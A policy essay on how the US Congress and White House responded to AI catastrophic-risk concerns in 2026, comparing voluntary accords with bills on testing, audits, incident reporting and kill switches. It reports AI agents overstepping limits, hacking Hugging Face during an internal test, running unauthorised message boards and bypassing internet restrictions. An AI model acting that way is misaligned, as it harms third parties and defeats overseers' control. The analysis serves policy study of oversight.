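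The researchers recorded whether each office clicked on the story or fact sheet, and whether it registered for or attended a webinar on AI that December. The percentages are relative increases, so if three in every 100 offices had responded to the control message, a 34% increase would bring the number to about four. Schiff and Schiff concluded that stories worked as well as expert information, and that the ethical theme worked as well as the economic one. Offices responded more in more professional legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy. The ethical messages engaged both parties, according to *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024).

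These results make it plausible that one researcher's resignation could attract as much notice in Congress as a 91-page technical report. But the experiment measured clicks and webinar attendance, not support for a bill. It predated ChatGPT, and its stories were about facial recognition and competition rather than extinction. Its subjects were also state legislators, most of whom have smaller staffs and face less lobbying than members of Congress.

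Experiments on other policies suggest that getting legislators' attention may not win their support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories could reduce state legislators' support for early childcare policies. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes a study of whether emails about substance use got the attention of state and federal policymakers. Adam Zelizer used a stronger measure, the positions legislators took on real bills. He explains in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* that he met about 75 legislators in a Southern state and briefed each on four bills picked at random from 16. The interviewer presents his findings as an optimistic account of lawmakers. A similar experiment on AI bills would show much more about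 persuasion than counting clicks.

### Constituents, advocates and money

Polls show concern about AI among supporters of both parties, which could push their legislators in the same direction. But legislators don't listen to all voters equally. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's research centre CSMaP, reports that state legislators take up issues that interest both their constituents and national politicians, and that politically engaged partisans in their states influence them more than other voters do. If the same is true in Congress, Republicans will respond less to the average worried voter than to active Republicans, who also hear the president dismiss the danger.

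Johnson's agenda in September suggests that practical complaints mattered more to House leaders. He planned a vote on a narrow bill on data centres but gave no sign of a broader effort to regulate AI.

Advocates put legislators in contact with experts and with each other. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reports that Sanders invited senators of both parties to hear three speakers on 16 September: the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Tegmark, who wants a federal agency to approve AI systems much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, pointed to a conference that featured both Sanders and the right-wing media host Steve Bannon. He thinks lawmakers are taking the risks more seriously, according to Cirrone (2026) in *MIT professor says AI risks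 are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*. Tegmark has an interest in saying so, because a movement looks more influential when it appears to unite opponents. Sanders had announced his proposed ban before the briefing, so the briefing cannot explain his position.

Money from AI companies reaches legislators through lobbying, advertising, events and election spending. The Wall Street Journal reported that industry groups were spending tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections. The groups generally chose one-sided races, and their spending sometimes cancelled out, so it is less likely to have decided many contests, though it could still have bought access to the winners.

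The companies also disagree about policy. Anthropic often favours stricter rules than its competitors, while OpenAI welcomes regulation in public but has sometimes privately warned against measures it considers too burdensome. Taylor Budowich, whose advocacy group supports Trump's AI agenda, accused those calling for government control of "naked political activism". Both sides have money and organised advocates, but neither the spending totals nor the ties between groups show that money or advocacy changed a particular legislator's position.

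### Before and after July 2026

The order of events gives a rough test of these explanations. WLRN's list of bills supplies most of the legislative dates below.

| Date | In Congress | Outside Congress |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Thune and Klobuchar introduce an AI accountability bill | |
| 2024 | Schumer's bipartisan working group recommends at least $32 billion for AI development and safeguards | |
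| September 2025 | Hawley and Blumenthal introduce the Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley attacks AI companies at the conservative conference |
| March 2026 | Blackburn cosponsors the Act | |
| 16–21 July 2026 | | Hugging Face discloses the breach, and OpenAI accepts responsibility |
| 23 July | Members introduce the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act | |
| 26 August | | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |
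| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce a ban on superintelligence | |
| 8 September | | Coxon resigns |
| 9–10 September | Gottheimer and Lawler announce the Stop Rogue AI Act; Luna calls for a special session; Hawley announces his OpenAI inquiry | |
| 12 September | | Amodei calls for a slower pace |
| 15 September | Hawley and Blumenthal press for a vote | |

The incident cannot have caused the concern members had already expressed by early 2026. It probably did not inspire most of the Frontier Act either. That bill would create a new under secretary of commerce and a system for licensing independent assessors, and its sponsors introduced it only two days after OpenAI accepted responsibility, so they must have drafted much of it earlier. The incident may still have changed some of the text or the date of introduction. Coxon's resignation also came too late to prompt the ban that Sanders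 and Casar had announced five days before.

For other steps, Gottheimer and Lawler cited the Hugging Face incident as a cause, while Hawley cited both the incident and the warnings from Anthropic employees. The timing also suggests that the warnings widened interest more than the incident did. A few members put forward proposals in the seven weeks after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the incident, whereas dozens spoke up in the three days after Coxon's post.

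But any of three other circumstances could have led members to speak in September even if Coxon had not resigned. The two reports on the incident had appeared less than two weeks before his resignation, Congress was about to return from its summer recess, and an election was eight weeks away. The table also cannot show what would have happened if the agents had never attacked Hugging Face.

### Conviction or opportunism

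A sceptic would say that many members wanted attention or votes. The journalist David Sirota dismissed the members as "Instagram influencers" who would probably do nothing. Some used the warnings to attack their opponents. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, told Solender that Republicans "should be ashamed" for doing nothing, and many Democrats spoke of taking up AI in 2027, after winning a majority. Congress's record also gives reason for doubt. AP notes that it did little to follow up the 2024 working group's report, and that even narrow technology bills have repeatedly failed.

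This charge fits the early sponsors less well. Thune and Klobuchar had a bill in 2023, and Hawley and Blumenthal had theirs ten months before the Hugging Face incident. Common Dreams, a progressive outlet sympathetic to Sanders, calls him one of the few members to warn consistently about AI's impact on society. Some members also took political risks. Hawley pressed for a vote the day after a president of his own party had called the danger a hoax. If a hard line on AI were an obvious way to win votes, more Democrats considering a presidential run would have endorsed Sanders's position in August instead of avoiding the question.

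However, legislators who took up AI early were sometimes worried about things other than extinction. Hawley's 2025 speech focused on workers, liberty and human worth, and Sanders had several reasons to distrust AI companies besides loss of control. We also can't infer much from the early sponsors' records about the dozens of members who joined them in September 2026. Their statements that week don't settle their motives either, because a member could have issued the same one out of fear after hearing Coxon or because the cause was popular.

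## The case for voluntary commitments and light national rules

President Trump, Speaker Mike Johnson and the Republicans who agree with them want AI companies to control the dangers of their own models. They think the government should enforce existing laws and Congress should add few new ones. Johnson told reporters on 15 September 2026 that the companies could regulate themselves, then said of the pace of development, "If they want to slow it down, they should," Roll Call reported. Two weeks later the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

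### The argument

Supporters of light rules argue that heavy ones would delay useful products along with dangerous ones. Trump vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution, Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Spending on data centres has already sped up the economy and lifted share prices, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told AP that innovation also includes work on making models safer. If he is right, a rule that slows all AI research could slow safety research too.

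They also warn against legislating early. Johnson said on 13 September that Congress can't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN. Amending a statute takes the same votes as passing one, so an early mistake can last for years. A fixed threshold of computing power, for example, could stay in force long after better training methods made it outdated. Senator Thom Tillis proposes that the industry go first, with "a kind of Manhattan Project" on self-regulation.

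Regulation may also protect large companies from small ones. In *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, a short article on an AI news site, Chen (2026) argues that the largest developers can absorb compliance costs that burden smaller rivals, and that executives who call for safety rules put themselves in a position to write them. The objection is weaker against a bill like the Frontier Act, which would base its audits and assessments on a company's revenue and resources. The objection also applies to voluntary standards if the largest companies meet to set them.

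Finally, supporters say that the law already punishes harm. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" Trump wrote on 14 September. Federal law forbids hacking, fraud and deceptive claims to consumers, whatever tools the offender uses. But crimes usually require intent, and nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. The threat of punishment may deter a careless company, but punishment comes after the harm and can't repair a catastrophe.

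### Denying the danger and accepting some of it

Opponents of heavy rules disagree about how much danger there is. Trump called the issue a hoax and a "sick conspiracy." For anyone who believes that, a rule against AI takeover has costs and no benefits. Johnson says only that the warnings are overstated. Tillis accepts that companies should face consequences for breaking rules the industry helped write, and Ted Cruz is working on a bill with a Democrat. More incidents could persuade Republicans like Tillis and Cruz to support a narrow law, but would be less likely to persuade someone who thinks the whole issue is a hoax.

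Trump's policy is somewhat at odds with his posts. In June he ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, apparently in response to their growing ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September, 15 days after the "hoax" post, he signed an accord on biological, chemical and hacking risks. He may see no contradiction, since a person can take rogue hacking seriously and still dismiss the idea that AI will take over the world.

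Politics may also explain the change. In *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, Eastland (2026) notes that AI had become a charged issue before the November elections and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter guardrails. She considers Trump's support for outside evaluators a real shift. Administration officials had distrusted many of these groups for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development.

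### The White House framework of March 2026

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out what light national rules would look like. It is a list of recommendations to Congress and binds nobody, as Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) note in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Besides its proposals on children, electricity costs, copyright, censorship and training, the White House asked Congress to:

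- create no new federal rulemaking body for AI
- leave AI products to the agencies that already oversee each sector, and to standards led by industry
- set up "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can usually try out products under relaxed rules
- override state AI laws that impose undue burdens, while leaving states free to enforce general laws on fraud and consumer protection
- stop states from penalising developers when a third party breaks the law with their models.

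In its recommendations on children, the White House also warned against "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation. The administration therefore relies on existing law to punish harm but asks Congress to limit some of the ways courts and states could apply that law to developers.

Only one recommendation in the White House framework deals directly with frontier models. It calls for national security agencies to have enough technical skill to understand what the models can do, and to consult developers when planning for any security concerns. The White House did not ask Congress to make companies submit models for testing, report incidents or stop a model that misbehaves. It published the framework four months before the Hugging Face incident.

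Relying on existing agencies works well for an AI product with a clear use, such as medical diagnosis or lending, because a regulator already knows the field. A general-purpose model that a company is still testing internally has no such regulator, but it can already cause harm, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Supporters could answer that criminal investigators and national security agencies can handle such cases, but those agencies would need to know about the tests.

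The framework still matters to Democrats because most routes to a federal law need Trump's signature. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with it, though he doubted they could easily do so while also satisfying their voters.

### The accord of September 2026

Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and sets out four "layers of controls and audits".

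The accord set no timetable. On 3 December administration officials met the companies and announced dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Layer | What each company undertakes | Date announced in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Process announced by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
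| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the work and receive reports from the internal team and the auditor | First review of compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to the text, it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into laws or regulations. The companies had already taken or promised some of the steps, AP reported. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and executives of the data company Palantir attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

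The accord gives companies flexibility because it names no common auditor or single testing method, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*. It also lets two companies meet the same commitment with very different audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the text does not define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that the audit misses the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would profit from stricter standards, but the gaps she describes are real. Her remedy includes minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties and independent review of their work, with requirements that smaller developers can afford.

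### Whether companies restrain themselves

OpenAI's conduct after July 2026 is the best recent evidence that companies will restrain themselves. In August it announced that it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got past limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with software tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It also shelved the October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI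 shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

These decisions were expensive for OpenAI, which was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu reported. No federal statute on frontier models required any of this.

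However, the pauses came after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. By August the company was under public scrutiny, and by September Senator Hawley was investigating it, so the threat of regulation may have been part of why it showed restraint. Supporters of light rules could accept this and argue that public pressure had worked without a new law. But outsiders can only press a company about problems they know of, and the public learned from OpenAI itself that its models were behind the Hugging Face breach.

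Anthropic's record shows how competition can weaken a promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets public rules for developing more dangerous models, once required it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that unconditional pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argues for caution more than most of its rivals, so if it could not keep such a promise, a less cautious company probably could not either.

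Anthropic still showed some restraint after dropping the pledge. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies have accepted short delays to fix particular faults. A truly dangerous model might require a long halt while competitors catch up, which would be much harder to accept.

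A joint agreement could make such a halt easier by spreading the burden across the industry. But the accord contains no promise to pause, and developers that agree to slow down together may face legal trouble. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Companies that want to hold back together may therefore need legal protection from Congress, which even a supporter of light rules could favour.

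### Enforcing a moral promise

When reporters asked whether the accord was binding, Trump answered, "I think it's morally binding" (Common Dreams, *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'*, 2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the phrase at a hearing the next day, saying companies could choose to stop being "morally bound" (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, 2026). Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, added that voluntary measures could not adequately protect critical infrastructure.

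Defenders of the accord can answer that a promise may change behaviour even if no court enforces it. Each company has now publicly accepted a standard against which customers, investors and journalists can judge it. Its auditor and board committee will be responsible for noticing problems. Federal consumer law could also help enforce the promise indirectly, because a company that claimed to have passed an audit it never commissioned could be sued for deception. The accord also allows for legislation if the commitments fail. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", although the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

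This reply answers only part of Blumenthal's objection. Deception law might apply to a company that lied about its audits, but probably not to one that openly withdrew from the accord. The accord also sets no penalty for a company that releases a model despite an auditor's warning. The board committee is supposed to ensure that the company fixes the problem, but its members also answer to shareholders who may want the release.

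The voluntary safety commitments that President Biden obtained from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023 give little reassurance, because they did not prevent the incidents of 2026. But they don't settle whether voluntary commitments work, since models were much weaker in 2023 and nobody knows whether a law passed then would have done better.

It is too early to judge compliance with the 2026 accord, because the companies' first deadlines fall on 31 December. In its statement of 3 December, the White House described plans rather than audit results, and said only that the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January. Outsiders may struggle to judge compliance even after that, because auditors report to a committee of the company's own board and the accord does not require their findings to be published.

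## The case for federal testing, audits and power to stop a model

Most AI safety bills with sponsors from both parties would turn promises like those in the September accord into legal duties. Federal agencies, or assessors they license, would check the most capable models, and some of the bills would let an official order a company to stop a model.

Supporters of these bills don't think a developer should have the final say over its own model. A developer that runs the tests, interprets the results and profits from a release has an incentive to interpret them favorably. Oversight also gets harder as models become more powerful, according to Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for every frontier developer. She told AP that "it's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing."

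Supporters add that when a rule binds every large developer, a cautious one loses less ground to its competitors. They also want a way to stop a model that is already out of control, when fines and lawsuits would come too late. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat behind one of the bills, wants the government to have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*.

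### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

S. 2938, the bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would require the Energy Department to set up a testing programme within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Anyone who develops an AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to join the programme and hand over what the department asks for, including code, training data and the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training that determine its behaviour).

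Government testers would then estimate how likely the system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which a system deceives its operators. Testers would try to defeat the model's safeguards as skilled attackers would, and the developer would receive a report on the risks they found.

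A developer that stays outside the programme or withholds information may not release its model. The fine for breaking either rule is at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. The bill requires developers to submit models for testing before they reach the market, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports. But it sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperates fully may still release a model that did badly. The bill also does not require developers to report incidents, and it does not give the department power to halt a model.

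The programme would mainly produce evidence for Congress. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to use the test results to recommend a permanent system of oversight, and then update the recommendation every year. The options could include licensing and even nationalisation, if superintelligence seemed likely. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Hawley and Blumenthal's approach suits legislators who accept that nobody yet knows what the right standard is, but it worries people who oppose regulation. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blogger's commentary, argues that compulsory disclosure backed by fines already amounts to regulation and would certainly lead to more. It also points out that the bill provides no new funding. Testing the most capable models requires scarce specialists and a great deal of computing power, so without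 money the programme could do very little.

### The Frontier Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's Frontier Act, H.R. 9925, is much longer and stricter. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which they released on 4 June 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they split up the draft because, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees.

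They introduced the Frontier Act on 23 July, as Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* confirms. The law firm Crowell & Moring dates it to June in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), probably because of the earlier draft. The firm counted 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November.

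The bill concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

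The US Congress's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers, with revenue and spending measured over the previous 36 months. Companies in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
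| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report every three months on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development | Hire a licensed assessor to review its safety continuously |

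Under the bill, an auditor checks whether a company followed its own safety framework, so a company could pass every audit by obeying a weak one. A licensed assessor provides a more demanding check by judging whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough, but only for the very largest developers.

The assessor judges whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessor must report at least every six months, to the company and to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security at the same time. The company then has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the assessor has another seven to judge whether the plan is adequate. The company must also publish a redacted version of the report, which the White House accord does not require.

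A developer of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the under secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Such incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Breaking the reporting or assessment rules can cost up to $1 million per violation per day.

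The secretary of commerce could also issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process has several stages:

- The secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the company a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent, the order can come first.
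- The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, where the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
- A provisional order lasts no more than 45 days. A final order needs a written finding, lasts 90 days, and can continue only if the secretary makes a new finding from the current facts.
- The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Before then it can bring only constitutional claims.

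The secretary must send Congress each order within three days. An order also covers modified versions of the model and, unless the order exempts them, later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company couldn't avoid the order by making a close copy. Violations carry civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks an order could face up to ten years in prison.

In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December. The bill may now lose its bipartisan sponsorship. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, Trahan is reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would widen incident reporting, add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, and leave stricter state laws in force.

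### Kill switches and narrower proposals

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would make developers maintain the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Companies would also have to report incidents, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

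Under the Lieu-Moran bill, the secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The threshold for an order is lower than in the Frontier Act. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that a loss-of-control event would be enough, as would unintended conduct that caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A company without a working kill switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that defied a shutdown order up to $20 million, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

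Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has a less strict bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require the switch but let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul feared that an open-ended mandate would reach search engines and medical software.

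The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, is aimed at organisations that use AI agents. According to WLRN, it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal technical standards agency, write guidelines on how to find agents, verify who built them, monitor what they do and decide whether that use is accepted. Such guidelines might have helped a company like Hugging Face notice an intruder sooner, but they don't cover how OpenAI tests its models.

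Some proposals come from Democrats alone. Mark Warner of Virginia, who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee in January, published a framework in July that includes a NIST-led process for testing and verifying models. He later introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. Maria Cantwell's framework would have developers promptly report loss of control over agents, dangerous cyber capabilities, failed safeguards and unsafe recursive self-improvement.

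In November two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, released an outline of another bill with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. That month Beyer and Moran also helped found an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which more than two dozen House members have joined. Its plans include helping to write AI bills.

The table sets these proposals beside the draft that three senators were negotiating in September.

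| Proposal | Who must act | Main duty | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Join a testing programme and share information | Energy Department tests models and advises Congress |
| Frontier Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Report incidents; larger firms also accept audits or assessments | Commerce licenses assessors and can suspend a model |
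| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Developers above cost and revenue thresholds | Maintain a means of shutdown; report incidents | Homeland Security can order a shutdown |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | Sellers of advanced models | Install a kill switch | Requires the switch but leaves its use to the company |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | Organisations that use AI agents | Track and monitor agents | NIST writes guidelines |
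| Warner's July framework | Model developers | Testing and verification | NIST leads the process |
| Cantwell's framework | Developers | Report serious incidents promptly | Receives reports |
| Senate draft (Cruz, Klobuchar, Thune) | Developers of the most advanced models | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Under discussion: auditors and power to block a release |

### The Senate talks

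For a few weeks in September, the most likely route to a federal law was the bill that Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were negotiating. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce it within a week. By the next day, the negotiators were disagreeing over how far it should go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026).

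The senators published no text of their proposal, so its terms come from aides and lobbyists who spoke anonymously. Its core was a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. Developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, such as help with building a nuclear or biological weapon. According to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of a model it judged unsafe, a decision the company could challenge in federal court.

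Four days later Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. The meaning of "reasonable" was unclear. A duty of care can adapt to changes in the technology more easily than a list of specific rules can, but companies might not learn what it requires until a regulator or judge rules against them.

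Thune argued that guardrails against the most serious threats wouldn't hurt the country in the AI race. Klobuchar insisted that developers must work with government experts to test and verify their models. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the main dispute became who would run the tests. If companies ran them, the bill would come close to the voluntary system Republicans already preferred. Government testers would need staff, access to models and legal authority, which is harder for opponents of regulation to accept.

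Time was also short. Cruz had cancelled a markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by 16 September the chance of action before the midterms was essentially gone. On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz told them, "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill", and said that any markup would have to wait until after the election.

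The dispute over testing may have done the most damage, though Cruz's remark doesn't establish that. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and Cantwell opposed giving up state laws for a weak federal standard. Trump had suggested on 14 September that existing law was enough, so Republicans had little reason to take political risks for a bill he might veto.

### The July incident under the two main bills

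Suppose one of the two main bills had been fully in force in July 2026, and OpenAI's models and finances put it in the highest tier of the Frontier Act.

The Risk Evaluation Act would have made a difference mainly before the incident. It covers developers as soon as they begin a training run, so the Energy Department could have asked for the unreleased prototype and tested whether it tended to go beyond its instructions. Even if testers had found the problem, OpenAI could have kept running its cyber tests with reduced safeguards, because the bill restricts only "deployment", which means providing access outside the developer's custody.

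Once the agents had broken into Hugging Face, the Risk Evaluation Act would not have required anyone to report the break-in or given any official the power to intervene. The department could later have demanded details of how OpenAI had trained the models, and used those details in its next recommendation to Congress. OpenAI would not have owed a fine if it had cooperated.

The Frontier Act would have required OpenAI to publish a framework covering its decisions about internal use and to give a licensed assessor access to its staff, records and systems. The assessor might have found the agents' unauthorised message boards. OpenAI would also have had to send the government quarterly summaries of the risks from models it used internally.

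The 72-hour rule would probably not have brought much earlier warning of the breach itself. OpenAI's staff linked their agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 23 July, but the company told the public on 21 July. A report on the message-board activity and forbidden internet access that an OpenAI team had seen in late May would have been far more useful.

Whether OpenAI would have had to report those signs depends on what "loss of control" means. The Frontier Act lists it as a critical safety incident but doesn't define it. The Risk Evaluation Act defines it broadly to include a system operating "beyond the scope intended" by its operators. That plainly fits what the agents did in May, but the act doesn't require developers to report loss of control. Adding some version of that definition to the Frontier Act would close the gap, though one that broad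 could also bring the government too many reports of trivial faults.

An emergency order could not have stopped the attack in its first days, because nobody at OpenAI or in government knew whose agents were responsible. Even on 20 July, the legal case for one would have been weak. The agents had reached a limited set of datasets and some credentials, and that harm was far below the Frontier Act's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The commerce secretary would have had to argue that the agents threatened something much worse. The AI Kill Switch Act would have given the homeland security secretary clearer grounds, since loss of control is enough by itself.

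The Frontier Act would have helped most with the investigation. The under secretary could have ordered an extra assessment, and the assessor could have asked for everything reasonably necessary for it. At OpenAI's request, the outside researchers who did investigate examined only 7 to 13 July. An assessor under the Act would also have had to report any material limit on its access. The Act penalizes companies for late reports, withheld access or defiance of an order, but not for the attack itself, and it leaves compensation for victims to other laws.

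### Objections to testing and audits

Tests for dangerous capabilities are still immature. A good test can show that a model is able to do something harmful, but a clean result may only mean that the testers asked the wrong questions. Assessors under the Frontier Act would have a harder task, since they must weigh a model's benefits against a small and uncertain chance of catastrophe. Two assessors could reach opposite answers without either making a mistake. Senator Paul concluded that Congress should study the technology before imposing broad requirements, and proposed a bipartisan committee. Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay.

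The main sponsors partly address the problem of weak tests. Hawley and Blumenthal would use testing to learn what standards are possible, so a flawed test would waste effort but wouldn't wrongly block a release. Obernolte and Trahan would make assessors explain how their methods will keep up with the technology, and Commerce would have to revoke an assessor's licence if its methods became obsolete. Weak tests are therefore a better argument against a strict pass mark than against collecting evidence. But they also make any emergency order harder to justify, because the government would have little firm evidence for it.

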